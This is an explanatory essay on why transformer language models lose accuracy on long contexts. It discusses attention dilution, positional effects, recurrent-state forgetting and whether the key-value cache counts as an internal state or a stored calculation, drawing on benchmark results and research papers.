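# Degraded Long-Context Performance: A State of the Transformer or a Property of Its Input?

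## The question and the parts of a transformer it turns on

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often do a task less accurately when the text in front of them (the context) is longer, even if the added text has nothing to do with the task. The technical name for this is long-context degradation. A more popular name, "context rot", comes from a Hacker News comment that Simon Willison (2025) quoted on his blog. The commenter said the decline began at around 100,000 tokens for Google's Gemini 2.5. A token is a word or piece of a word, the unit a language model reads and writes. Some writers call the decline fatigue, which implies that something in the model has changed, as it does when a person gets tired, but it is hard to say what.

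Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), a technical report from a company that works on retrieval for AI applications, gives a typical case. A user's chat history mentions a gardening workshop and, elsewhere, planting tomato saplings. The user asks how many days passed between the two. The answer is six, or seven counting the last day. Given the full history, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 replied that it could not work this out because the history did not give the dates, although both dates were there. Chroma ran 306 such questions, once with the full history, which averaged about 113,000 tokens, and once with only the relevant passages, about 300 tokens. Every model did markedly better on the short version.

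### How a transformer produces one token

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that predicts the next token of a text. The network's computation depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers set during training and unchanged while the model runs. It also depends on the context, the whole sequence of tokens the model works from at a given moment, including its own earlier output. The chat history, the gardening question and the model's reply so far are all part of one context.

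Tokens influence one another through attention, the operation by which a token draws on earlier tokens, in shares that add up to one. At every layer of the network, each token yields a query, a key and a value, which are lists of numbers. The layer compares the current token's query *q* with the key *k* of every token so far and converts the results into shares:

share of token *j* = exp(*q* · *k*ⱼ / √*d*) / Σᵢ exp(*q* · *k*ᵢ / √*d*)

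Here *d* is the length of the query and key lists, and the sum runs over all tokens up to and including the current one. The layer then mixes the values of those tokens in these proportions. Each additional token adds a term to the denominator, so irrelevant text always reduces the relevant passage's proportion at least slightly. The size of the reduction depends on the scores that the weights produce.

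In a tutorial on the mechanism, Raschka uses the two-word prompt "Time flies" as an example. The network first processes the whole prompt in one pass and stores the keys and values of both words at every layer. From the last word, it computes a score for each possible next token. Suppose the selection rule picks "fast". On the next step, the network processes only that word. Each layer computes a query, a key and a value for "fast", compares the query with the two stored keys and the new one, and adds the new key and value to the store. The network then computes scores for the token after "fast", and the cycle repeats.

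That store is the key-value cache, or cache for short. Appending to it does not change the older entries, so the keys and values for "Time" and "flies" stay the same after the step. The cache does not include queries, because later tokens' computations don't use them. A transformer can also run without a cache, but it would then have to process "Time flies fast" through all its layers from the beginning, computing the same keys and values for the first two words again. The cache is recomputable in the sense that the weights and the tokens in the context are enough to rebuild it. Keeping it saves only some of the computation, since the model must still compare each new query with every stored key. A step late in a long text therefore takes more computation and memory than an early one, but this does not by itself make the answer worse.

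A session is one run of a model on one growing context, with its cache. Separate requests normally start from an empty cache, as Raschka notes, so nothing carries over from a long session with one user to the next.

### Evidence that length alone does harm

The decline is hard to measure because longer tasks are usually harder. In Graphwalks, a test from OpenAI, the model must search outward from one point in a network of links. A longer input means a bigger network, so a lower score could come from the extra searching. Chroma avoided this problem by keeping the task fixed and changing only the amount of text around it.

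Most of its experiments extend the needle-in-a-haystack test. The experimenter hides one sentence in unrelated text and asks a question that only this sentence answers. One of Chroma's questions was about the best writing advice the user had got from a college classmate, and the hidden sentence recommended writing every week. The haystacks were research papers or essays by the programmer Paul Graham, which Chroma searched beforehand to make sure they contained no other answer to the question. Chroma tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3, at eight input lengths and with the needle in eleven positions, for a total of 194,480 calls.

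Accuracy fell with length in every experiment, and it fell faster when the needle's wording was less similar to the question's. The better models found even these less similar needles in short inputs, so the drop came from the added text rather than the difficulty of the question. Adding one sentence that resembled the needle but didn't answer the question lowered accuracy further, and adding four lowered it more. Models did better on the chat-history questions when they wrote out their reasoning first, but they still did worse on the full versions than on the short ones.

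One result is hard to reconcile with the idea that processing text wears a model down. Chroma shuffled the haystack's sentences into random order, which kept the amount of text the same, and all 18 models did better on the shuffled version than on the coherent one. The size of the decline therefore depends on more than the number of tokens processed.

Chroma does not propose a mechanism for any of these results, and as a company that works on retrieval, it has some commercial interest in showing that long contexts work poorly. But it published its code, and others have found similar declines. The models date from mid-2025, so the figures are out of date.

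### How large the decline is in 2026

The best recent series of scores comes from OpenAI's test MRCR v2. The model is given a long conversation in which the user makes eight near-identical requests, and it must return the reply to one of them, such as the third. The blog CodingFleet reprints OpenAI's scores for two models from earlier in 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released that September, adds two more. Lengths are in thousands (K) or millions (M) of tokens.

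| Model | 4K–8K | 128K–256K | 256K–512K | 512K–1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.3% | 79.3% | 57.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.1% | 87.5% | 81.5% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 100.0% | 96.3% |

GPT-5.4 lost about 61 points between the shortest conversations and the longest, while GPT-6 Astra lost less than four between the two longest bands. Comparisons with other companies' models are less reliable because each source runs the test with its own settings for how long the model may reason (*Long Context Benchmarks*, 2026). The change within OpenAI's series is too large for these settings to matter much. Willison commented that OpenAI "may have vanquished" one of the field's standing problems.

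That may be right for this kind of retrieval, but it is less clear for other tasks. Models were already scoring close to perfect on the plain needle test when Chroma showed that their scores again declined with length if the question matched the needle less closely. The same could happen with a harder version of MRCR. On Graphwalks, Claude Mythos 5 still fell from 91.1 at 256,000 tokens to 79.4 at a million, according to Anthropic's system card as quoted by Agentpedia. The scale rewards answers for being both complete and correct. Some of that drop comes from the larger graph rather than the length. On a simpler question, which asks only for the points that link directly to a given one, the same model scored 97.5 at a million tokens.

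Anthropic's newer documents do not help separate the two explanations. The long-context section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports a single test, in which the model rebuilds a program from its compiled form and documentation. Fable 5.1 passed 87.6% of the hidden checks in sessions of up to a million tokens, but the card does not break down the results by length. Anthropic's statement that the earlier Fable 5 "stays focused across millions of tokens" describes long working sessions and is not a measurement of this kind.

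Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, still show the problem. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) tested four leading ones on long search tasks and found that, as the context grew, they more often gave up or offered an uncertain answer too early. In *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs*, Wang, Min and Zou (2026) report that the reading-comprehension score of the small model Qwen2.5-7B dropped sharply, from about 0.55 to 0.30, as the text went from 40% to 50% of the maximum length. They left every text at its natural length to avoid artefacts from cutting or padding. The longer texts are therefore different texts with different questions, so their design, unlike Chroma's, cannot rule out that some were harder.

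So the decline is real, and its size depends heavily on the model. At a million tokens, GPT-5.4 loses most of its accuracy on MRCR, while GPT-6 Astra loses very little. Anyone who claims that length itself is exhausting has to explain why the same length exhausts one set of weights and hardly affects another.

### What could be tired

Two premises make the word "fatigue" awkward here. The weights stay fixed while the model runs, and replay (feeding exactly the same context to the same weights from an empty cache) produces the same decline, apart from rounding and any deliberate randomness in choosing tokens. A copy of Claude Sonnet 4 that started a second ago should do as badly on the long gardening history as one that has been answering questions all year. The decline is history-independent, meaning that it depends on which tokens are in the context and not on how or when they got there.

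This raises two questions. The first is whether the cache is an internal state that the model accumulates or only a stored calculation. The second is whether a decline that depends only on the text in the context can count as fatigue, since people ordinarily use the word for the after-effect of exertion.

Both questions are easy to muddle because "the model" can mean several things. One is the weights, which do not change during a session. Users rely on this without thinking about it. The Hacker News commenter who coined "context rot" worked around the problem by having the model summarise its work and then starting a new instance with only the summary. The new instance runs on the same weights, so starting it would not have helped if the weights had degraded.

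"The model" can also mean the session, which does change as the text grows. By the end of the gardening history, the cache holds keys and values for some 113,000 tokens at every layer, compared with about 300 for the short version. The cache is the physical difference between a model early in a text and the same model late in it. But the session need not have computed these entries itself. Raschka explains that serving systems can reuse the cache for an identical opening passage from one request to another, provided the model, tokens and positions match, so a session can begin with its cache already filled.

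The remaining candidate is the process that feeds each output back in, so that, as Chroma puts it, a model's output "also belongs to its input". In the needle tests, the model receives one long text and gives one short answer, so its own earlier mistakes cannot explain the failures there. They may matter a good deal when the output is long. In another of Chroma's experiments, models had to copy a series of up to 10,000 words that were all the same except one. When asked to copy 5,000 words, Qwen3-8B at one point stopped copying and wrote "I don't know, but I need to take a break", along with thoughts of fresh air and the beach, and then wrote much the same passage over and over. Sentences like these are common in human writing, and once one is in the context it makes the next more likely, so the repetition can be explained without assuming the model was tired.

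Some processes also store information outside the context. In OpenAI's coding tool Codex, GPT-6 Astra can write notes that carry over when its context fills up, and can search earlier contexts, according to OpenAI. Two such runs could have the same tokens in context at some moment and still continue differently because their files differ. The process as a whole then retains more of its past than the current context contains, even though both runs use the same weights and each cache can be rebuilt from the text.

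## What changes inside the network as the context grows

The weights stay fixed during ordinary inference (running a trained model without training it further), so only the cache and the text carry information from one token to the next. *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* (Oren, Hassid and colleagues, 2024) describes the cache's growth with an equation in which each step adds one row to a table of keys and one to a table of values.

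GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, has 12 layers. Each layer runs 12 attention operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values. Every head stores a 64-number key and a 64-number value for each token read, so the model stores 18,432 numbers per token.

### Why new tokens leave old entries alone

Adding a token leaves the old rows unchanged, even though above the first layer each token's key comes from a representation that already includes information from other tokens. Pakniyat (2026) proves this in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* and calls the property causal prefix invariance. It depends on the causal mask, which lets each token use information only from itself and earlier tokens. The proof is easiest to follow with the prompt "Time flies" and the new word "fast".

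1. The network turns each token into a row of numbers that depends on the token and its position. Adding "fast" adds a third row, and the first two stay as they were.
2. Each layer rescales every row using only the numbers in that row, then multiplies it by fixed weights to get a query, a key and a value. The first two rows therefore give the same results as before.
3. The layer compares queries with keys. "Time" and "flies" would now each have a score for "fast", but the mask replaces that score with minus infinity. Since e^(−∞) is zero, "fast" gets no share of their attention and adds nothing to the denominator, so their other shares stay the same too.
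4. The layer mixes the same values in the same shares. The rest of the layer, a small feed-forward network known as an MLP, works on each row separately, so it also gives the first two rows the same output as before.
5. That output is the next layer's input, where the same argument applies, and so on to the top.

"Fast" draws on the two older words, but this affects only its own row. Without a mask, as in bidirectional models, each new word could change the rows of all the others, and this kind of cache would not work.

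Pakniyat writes the proof for a GPT-2-style model, which adds a learned list of numbers for each absolute position. Most current models use rotary position encoding instead, which turns each query and key by an angle set by its own position. Later tokens have no effect on that angle, so the argument carries over. A key stored at the tenth token is still the same key at the hundred-thousandth, unless the serving software deliberately compresses or evicts it. (The second part of the proposition, that the cache is an exact internal state, is a separate claim.)

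The guarantee covers only text that comes after a sentence. Text inserted before the sentence can change its keys, because its tokens attend to that earlier text. In a needle test with filler on both sides, the needle's entries may therefore differ between the short and long versions. Any difference arises when the network computes the entries, which do not change afterwards.

### How accuracy can fall while the cache stays intact

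Attention shares must add up to one, so an unchanged key can still lose influence. Suppose one token holds the answer, and its key scores 8 points higher than the keys of *n* equally irrelevant tokens. Its share is then

e⁸ / (e⁸ + *n*)

Since e⁸ is about 2,981, the share is about 0.75 with 1,000 irrelevant tokens, 0.23 with 10,000 and 0.03 with 100,000. If those tokens all come after the relevant one, the relevant token's key is the same in all three cases, and the share falls only because the denominator grows.

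Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, call this score dilution and prove a general version. If at least *m* distractors score within Δ of the relevant key, the key's share of attention is at most 1/(1 + *m*e^(−Δ)). In the example, every distractor trails by exactly 8, so Δ = 8. The paper also shows that the key's lead must grow with the logarithm of the context length to guarantee a fixed share against the worst distractors. In the example, each tenfold increase in length requires a lead about 2.3 points larger.

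The Qwen models and the context-extension method YaRN build a correction of this kind into the attention formula by multiplying the scores by a factor that grows with log *n*. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical justification for this scaling. The last column below applies such a factor to the example, set to equal 1 at 1,000 distractors.

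| Irrelevant tokens | Share with a lead of 8 | Lead needed for a share of 0.75 | Share with log scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 8.0 | 0.75 |
| 10,000 | 0.23 | 10.3 | 0.81 |
| 100,000 | 0.03 | 12.6 | 0.86 |

With the scaling, the share rises instead of falling, so longer text does not inevitably cause dilution. Dilution depends on the formula and on how large a lead the weights produce, which may partly explain why models differ so much at the same length.

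There is good evidence that dilution happens in real models. *LaPA²* (2025) measured the attention that a model pays to a fixed opening passage while it writes, and reports that this attention falls roughly as one over the length. Bansal and colleagues also measured accuracy, using two tasks. In one, the model had to find and fix a single-line bug inserted into a large code repository, of which it was shown between 5 and 10,000 lines. In the other, it had to find the one error in a bank's transaction log of 25 to 500 operations. As the surrounding text grew, the accuracy of the small model Qwen3-4B fell sharply in both tasks, and attention to the relevant tokens also fell. Letting the model reason first helped with short inputs but hardly at all with long ones. Their explanation is that reasoning tokens use the same attention, so a reasoning token that gives the evidence a tiny share of its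 attention can pass on very little of that evidence.

Their remedy is more informative about fatigue. They ran the model over the text once, froze all the keys and values, and then took a few small training steps on only the weights that produce queries. Qwen3-4B's score on questions about long dialogues rose from 30.8 to 43.6. The cache had not changed, so at least some of the missing answers had been recoverable from it, but the original queries had failed to pick them out. The gains were smaller on summarisation, where finding one passage matters less. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026), which tested retrieval at around a million tokens, also attributes the degradation to dilution. It studies two repairs: making the attention formula depend on length, and shortlisting documents so that fewer tokens compete.

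The worked example leaves out a good deal, including the differences between real distractors. The first few tokens of a text often attract a large share of the attention whatever they contain, an effect known as an attention sink. *FocuSFT* (2026) reports that, in a 4,096-token sample, a model fine-tuned in the standard way gave only 13.5% of its attention to the content of the context, and that the paper's own training method raised this to 41.4%. A distractor's key also depends on the text before it, so the order of the sentences can matter. All the models Chroma tested did better when the haystack was shuffled, which would have made no difference if every irrelevant token kept the same score.

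A real model also has many heads and layers. *AdaRoPE* (2026) argues that heads need different amounts of scaling as the text grows, so no single lead describes a whole model. One head with a large share on the right token may be enough for a correct answer, and a small share may do little harm if the irrelevant values largely cancel out. The example also assumes the standard attention formula. An alternative in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) can give low-scoring tokens a share of exactly zero, so adding more of them need not dilute the other tokens' shares. Finally, the example ignores position, which matters a lot.

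### Decline without competing text

If dilution were the whole explanation, removing the competition should remove the decline. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They split short problems into evidence followed by a question, and inserted filler between the two. They used problems from GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions) and HumanEval (programming), and a simple task of their own in which the model adds up three of 50 listed variables. They ran the full set of tests on two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

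The first experiment used Paul Graham's essays as filler, and a separate test checked whether the model could recite the evidence and question word for word. With 30,000 tokens in the prompt, Llama could recite both for 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems, but its accuracy on them still fell by 24.2%, so it got worse at using text that it could almost always find.

They then replaced the essays with blank spaces. This generally helped, but both models still lost at least 7 points on every task at 30,000 spaces. Llama lost 48 points on the variable sums, and Mistral lost 30 on GSM8K. Spaces carry hardly any meaning, but they are still tokens with keys, so they can take some of the attention. In the strictest version, the researchers masked the filler so the model could attend only to the evidence and the question. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

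| Task | Llama, no filler | Llama, 30,000 masked | Mistral, no filler | Mistral, 30,000 masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable sums | 97.0 | 47.0 | 66.0 | 32.0 |
| GSM8K | 86.1 | 66.5 | 64.5 | 49.4 |
| MMLU | 62.8 | 41.7 | 53.8 | 42.0 |
| HumanEval | 57.3 | 7.3 | 34.8 | 26.9 |

Dilution cannot explain these losses. Masked tokens add nothing to the softmax denominator, so it has the same number of terms as in the short version. The cache entries for the evidence are also the same, since the evidence comes first and the causal mask keeps later tokens from affecting it. The distance between the evidence and the question does change, however, and rotary encoding makes the score between a query and a key depend on how far apart they are. Du and colleagues connect their result to earlier work that attributes such losses to a positional bias from training. Llama's HumanEval score fell further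 with masked filler than with spaces (50 points against 19.4), which is consistent with this explanation, since an empty gap of 30,000 positions may be even less like the training texts than a gap full of spaces.

Small block-diffusion models, which write text a block at a time, show a more extreme case. *Fixed State, Long Reach* (2026) reports that models trained on 1,024-token sequences almost always found a hidden passkey within that length. At twice the length, the attention-based model's success rate fell to 12%, which the paper attributes to positions and lengths not seen in training.

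Du and colleagues also tried to rule out distance by putting the spaces before the evidence, so that the evidence and the question were always next to each other. Accuracy still fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral. They conclude that length alone does harm, but the two controls don't establish this because neither removes both distance and competition for attention. Masking the filler leaves the distance, and putting the spaces in front leaves 30,000 unmasked tokens competing for attention. With rotary encoding, there is good reason to expect no decline in a control that removed both. Attention scores stay the same when every token that the model can attend to moves by the same number of positions, so masked filler in front of the whole problem should give the same answer apart from rounding.

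The experiments show that performance can decline without dilution, and that a model can recite a passage yet still fail to use it well. It is less certain how far these results apply to newer models. Llama and Mistral are small and old, and 30,000 tokens is close to Mistral's claimed limit of 32,000. The researchers also tested three commercial models, but only with spaces, and their performance mostly declined less. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 got every variable sum right at every length, and Gemini did slightly better on GSM8K with the spaces than without them. The Claude results may be unreliable because the rows for two different tasks are identical, probably by mistake.

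The simplest fix in the study was to have the model copy out the evidence and then solve the problem in a new, short prompt. With 26,250 tokens of essays in the original prompt, this raised Mistral's GSM8K accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%.

### Models that overwrite what they have read

In some other designs, stored information really does deteriorate as the text goes on. A recurrent model carries a state of fixed size from token to token instead of a growing cache. Mamba-2, one of the best-known recent examples, updates the state *h* of each head by the rule

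*h*ₜ = αₜ*h*ₜ₋₁ + *B*ₜ*x*ₜ

Here *x*ₜ is what the new token contributes, *B*ₜ determines where the state stores it, and αₜ is the fraction of the old state that remains. Every token changes the whole state. If α were always 0.9999, about 37% of a token's original contribution would be left after 10,000 further tokens, and less than 0.005% after 100,000. The stored trace itself shrinks, whereas in the transformer example the relevant key stayed the same and lost its share of attention to other keys.

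Such a model can lose information through fading or interference. *Mamba with Hierarchical Memory* (2026) describes fading as a built-in limit, because the retention factor has to stay slightly below one on average to keep the numbers from growing out of control. Interference occurs because a model can read back one item cleanly only if its address is at right angles to the others, and a Mamba-2 head with addresses of 128 numbers has at most 128 such directions. If it stores more items than that, reading one also returns parts of others.

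Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Stuffed Mamba* that interference was the main problem in state collapse, Mamba-2's failure on texts longer than those it was trained on. Within the training length of 8,000 tokens, all but the smallest models could recall a hidden five-digit passkey almost perfectly. Beyond 16,000 tokens they did poorly or failed completely, even when the passkey was among the most recent tokens, which fading of older tokens alone would not explain. Some heads still retained over 99.7% of the first token's contribution after 8,000 tokens, and values in some heads' states grew sharply past the training length. Making the models forget slightly faster, without retraining, reduced the degradation.

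They attribute this to training on short texts, where a model can do well without learning to forget because its state never fills up. The training length a model needed to learn to forget grew in proportion to the size of its state. After further training on longer texts, a model with 370 million weights could find the passkey almost every time in texts of 256,000 tokens. But the filler in this test is repetitive, so a longer text gives the model little more to remember.

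Comparisons between recurrent models and transformers can look contradictory. In the *Fixed State, Long Reach* experiment, a Mamba model found 76% of the passkeys at twice the training length, while an attention model found 12%. But in a larger comparison in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025), full attention found 99% of passkeys at 128,000 tokens, while a hybrid of Mamba-2 and short-range attention found 7%. The results probably differ because Tandon and colleagues fine-tuned all their models at 128,000 tokens, so the attention model had trained on every position in the test. Attention can therefore fail at unfamiliar positions even when every entry in its cache is intact. A recurrent model can handle those positions but still fail because its state no longer holds the detail.

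*The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) also found better exact recall with a growing cache, in a much smaller test. On sequences of only 32 tokens, a transformer recalled all ten items, the test's maximum, while the two Mamba models recalled only one. But another fixed-state design recalled nine, so a fixed state is not always that limited in practice.

This matters in practice because some large models, including NVIDIA's Nemotron-H and Moonshot's Kimi Linear, have recurrent layers, in which old entries do not stay unchanged. But running the same text through the same weights from the same starting state would produce the same degraded traces.

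### Models that change their weights while reading

Test-time training goes further by updating some of the model's weights as it processes the context. The model predicts each next token, compares its prediction with the actual token, and adjusts those weights to reduce the error.

In TTT-E2E, the version by Tandon and colleagues, attention reaches back only 8,000 tokens. The model updates its weights once for every 1,000 tokens it reads, changing only the MLP layers in the last quarter of its blocks. Each of these blocks also has a second MLP that stays fixed, so that reading a long text does not erase what the model learned in its original training. That training favors starting weights that lead to good predictions after the updates.

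With 3 billion weights, TTT-E2E predicted the next token slightly better than full attention at every length up to 128,000 tokens, and it processed the longest texts 2.7 times as fast. But it recalled details very poorly. Its passkey test scores were 0.46 at 16,000 tokens, 0.24 at 32,000, 0.13 at 64,000 and 0.06 at 128,000, almost exactly what one would expect if it found the passkey only when it was within the last 8,000 tokens. The updated weights had apparently retained what was useful for predicting the rest of the book but not the passkey, as Tandon and colleagues acknowledge when they describe the method as compression.

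Researchers have more recently tried to combine the two kinds of storage. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) writes information from the prompt into "fast weights", which the model can use alongside the cache when processing later tokens. The query-only method of Bansal and colleagues also changes weights, but does so after the model has processed the text and leaves the cache unchanged.

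Models like TTT-E2E update their weights as they read, so the claim that nothing in the network has changed is false for them. A copy that has read 100,000 tokens has different weights from one that has just started, and it would answer a new question differently even if someone deleted the text, unless the software also restored the original weights. This change is not obviously fatigue, since it is meant to improve prediction and did so in these tests. Tandon and colleagues point out that the changing weights can also be regarded as the state of a recurrent model, so the line between weights and state depends partly on how one describes the system.

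### Whether context acts as a weight update

One result seems to blur that line for ordinary transformers too. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, show that the effect of a context on a transformer block is mathematically the same as that of removing the context and changing the weights. In a block, attention produces a list of numbers, which the MLP then multiplies by its first weight matrix, *W*. Write *A*(*C*, *x*) for the attention output at token *x* with the context *C*, and *A*(*x*) for the output without it. The smallest change to *W* that makes up for the missing context is

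Δ*W* = *W*(*A*(*C*, *x*) − *A*(*x*)) *A*(*x*)ᵀ / ‖*A*(*x*)‖²

Suppose, for example, that all the quantities are single numbers, *W* is 2, and attention gives 4.5 with the context and 3 without it. The ordinary result is 2 × 4.5 = 9. Without the context, the block would need a weight of 3 to reach 9, so the context has the same effect as adding 1 to the weight. For another token, attention gives 5.5 with the context and 5 without it. The ordinary result is 11, and matching it without the context takes a weight of 2.2, so the same context is equivalent to adding only 0.2.

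The formula above covers one simplified block, and the paper extends it to a stack of blocks with the connections real transformers have. In a ten-layer transformer trained on small regression problems, the two calculations agreed to about one part in a million. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the original result to every position in the text and to later blocks with layer normalisation. The mathematics is not in doubt, but the experiments in both papers cover simple regression tasks, not large language models.

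Taken literally, the premise that the weights stay fixed still holds. Dherin and colleagues call the update implicit because the hardware never carries it out. The stored *W* is the same before and after, and the update disappears with the context. In TTT-E2E, by contrast, the adjustment changes the stored numbers and can outlast the text. The implicit update also depends on the token being processed, as the second token in the example shows, so in general no single new set of weights can exactly replace the context. Dherin and colleagues construct a fixed "thought patch" that approximates the effect for many tokens at once, but they tested it only on a single-layer model.

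The result is also too general to show that anything has built up or worn out. It holds for any prompt and any weights, including the random weights of an untrained network, and even if a recurrent layer replaces attention. Dherin and colleagues also describe the sequence of implicit updates as a form of gradient descent, the standard training method. They note that any sequence of additive updates can be written that way, so the interesting part is which updates occur. In their regression tests, the implicit updates resembled those from real fine-tuning. This finding concerns how models learn from examples in a prompt, not whether performance declines.

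The theorem redescribes what fixed weights do with a context, so it is consistent with the premise that the weights are fixed. But it counts against an inference people sometimes draw from that premise, that the model must be the same system late in a text as it was at the beginning. For any given token, a long context can alter the computation as much as a change of weights would.

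## Whether the key-value cache is a state or a stored calculation

In an ordinary transformer session, only the text and the cache carry over from one token to the next. Anyone can read the text, but the cache is harder to classify. To a control theorist, it looks like the internal state of a machine. Engineers mostly think of it as a way to save time, which *Beyond Speedup* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes as its usual role. The classification seems to matter for fatigue, because a tired system must be in a different state from a rested one, and a table of saved results doesn't seem able to get tired.

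### What control theorists mean by a state

Rudolf Kalman popularized state descriptions in control engineering. His *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (1963) describes the state as the smallest amount of information about a system's past that is enough to predict how that past will affect its future. The standard example is a set of particles obeying Newton's laws. Their present positions and momenta, together with the forces that act from now on, determine all their later motion, so how the particles got there is "immaterial". The forces are the system's inputs, and anything an observer can measure directly is an output.

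In *Assignment and Local State*, a section of *Structure and Interpretation of Computer Programs*, Harold Abelson and Gerald Jay Sussman say that an object has state "if its behavior is influenced by its history". A bank account has state in this sense, because whether a customer can withdraw $100 depends on every earlier deposit and withdrawal. But the bank could decide without remembering those transactions, because the current balance sums up everything about them that matters.

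Kalman (1968), in *Lectures on Controllability and Observability*, gives a precise test, which he credits to the mathematician Anil Nerode. Let *f* be the rule that turns a sequence of inputs into an output. Two input histories *u* and *u*′ are equivalent if

*f*(*u* followed by *v*) = *f*(*u*′ followed by *v*) for every continuation *v*

A state is then a class of equivalent histories. Depositing $100 in an empty account puts it in the same state as depositing $150 and withdrawing $50, because any later series of transactions gives the same results in both cases.

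Language models usually choose tokens with some randomness, so for them the test has to compare probabilities. *Prediction Processes; Markovian (and Conceivably Causal) Representations of Stochastic Processes*, a notebook page by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, treats histories as the same state if they give the same distribution over future events. By this definition, a series of fair coin tosses has only one state, because past tosses don't change the odds of future ones.

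The requirement for having a state in this sense is easy to meet. Rojas and Wachel (2022) prove in *On state-space representations of general discrete-time dynamical systems* that every system has a state description if it works in discrete steps, responds only to inputs it has already received, and would respond the same way if all the inputs came later. A program that repeats the previous word has a state, and so does a brake pad that gets thinner with each use, whose state includes its remaining thickness. Fatigue would therefore be part of a system's state, but most systems with a state are not fatigued.

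### The cache as an exact state

The second part of Pakniyat's proposition says that the cache meets this definition when a transformer reads one token at a time. It consists of two equations:

next cache = *φ*(cache, token)

output = *η*(cache, token)

The output is the list of scores for every possible next token. The functions *φ* and *η* depend on the weights, which stay fixed.

The proof follows the new token up through the network. The number of rows already in the cache gives the token's position, and its position and identity together determine its starting row of numbers. Each layer then uses nothing from the earlier tokens except their keys and values, which are in the cache and have not changed. The calculation therefore gives exactly the scores that a full pass over the text would give, without needing the earlier tokens themselves.

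Suppose, for example, that a toy transformer has one layer, one head, no position encoding and queries that are all zero. Every attention score is then zero, so all tokens get equal attention and the output is the average of their values. The values are 2 for "Time", 4 for "flies" and 9 for "fast". The table omits the keys because they don't affect the output.

| Token read | Values in cache before | Output | Values in cache after |
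|---|---|---|---|
| Time | none | 2 | 2 |
| flies | 2 | 3 | 2, 4 |
| fast | 2, 4 | 5 | 2, 4, 9 |

To produce the 5 in the last row, the machine needs only the cache (2, 4) and the new token's value, 9.

In Pakniyat's second equation, the output depends on the current token as well as the cache, because the cache holds keys and values but not the top layer's result for the latest token, which the model needs to compute its scores. *Bottlenecked Transformers* (Oomerjee, Fountas and colleagues, 2025) also calls the cache the model's "memory state", but adds this result when describing everything through which the past affects the next stretch of text. The two accounts differ only in whether they count the result as part of the state, since the general form that Rojas and Wachel use also lets the output depend on both the state and the current input.

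Oren and colleagues reach a similar description starting from recurrent networks. They define a "multi-state" recurrent network, whose state is a table instead of a single list, and show that a transformer layer is such a network, with one row for each token read. They consider the state unbounded, even though a model is trained on texts up to some fixed length, because the model never drops a row and can process longer texts if there is enough memory.

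### Exact but not minimal

Pakniyat also calls the cache a "minimal sufficient statistic". A statistic is sufficient if it keeps everything about the past that can affect the future, and minimal if it keeps nothing else. If the cache were minimal, two caches would differ only when some continuation could reveal the difference. The proposition proves only that the cache is sufficient.

In the toy transformer, the cache is not minimal. "Time flies" leaves the values (2, 4), and "flies Time" leaves (4, 2). If the next token has value *w*, the output is (6 + *w*)/3 after either history, and the two outputs keep matching however the text continues. The histories are therefore equivalent by Nerode's test, but their caches differ. A running total and a count, here 6 and 2, would be enough to compute the output, just as the bank needs only the balance and not the ledger. Pakniyat's proposition holds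 for any weights, including weights like these, so the cache can't be minimal in general.

It is less clear how far real models depart from minimality. In the first layer, a token's key and value depend only on the token and its position, so different texts almost always produce different caches. In a model with billions of weights, it may be rare for two different caches to give exactly the same predictions for all later text, although many of the differences are probably too small to matter.

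Oren and colleagues provide some evidence by discarding parts of the cache. Once the cache reached a set size, their method dropped the token getting the least attention at each step. They tested models from the LLaMA-2, Mistral and Yi families on whole books, split into pieces of 4,096 tokens. With room for only 512 tokens, the models' perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict the text, stayed within 0.4 points of its value with the full cache. But answering questions about research papers required about half the full cache for scores to come within a point of the original. Most entries add little when the task is to guess the next word of a novel, but a question can be about almost any detail. Nerode's test considers every possible continuation, including such questions, so an entry that rarely matters can still be part of the minimal state.

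Theory also gives a reason to expect surplus detail. Oomerjee and colleagues prove that a model can predict its training texts well only if its cache shares a lot of information with the text so far. They point out that each cache contains all the earlier ones, and that each of those had to help predict the next token. By the end of a long text, the cache still holds what the model needed for predictions it made thousands of tokens ago, even if nothing later depends on that information.

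Their remedy is a second, smaller network that rewrites recent cache entries, and a few older ones, at the end of each line of reasoning. It improved scores on mathematics tests by up to 6.6 percentage points. It also did better than a version with added pause tokens, which give the model extra computation without rewriting the cache, so extra computation alone may not explain the gain. Still, the better scores do not show that surplus detail had been causing the mistakes.

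### The cache as a stored calculation

The opposing view is that the cache is memoization, in which a program saves a result to avoid calculating it again. If so, deleting the cache should affect only speed. In exact arithmetic this is true, because the model can recompute the deleted keys and values and get the same scores for the next token, although real hardware may round differently.

Without a cache, a model processing 1,000 tokens one at a time would have to process one token, then two, then three, up to 1,000, for a total of 500,500. With a cache, it processes only 1,000. The cache takes up far more room than the text, however. GPT-2 small stores 18,432 numbers per token in its cache, while the text requires one number per token.

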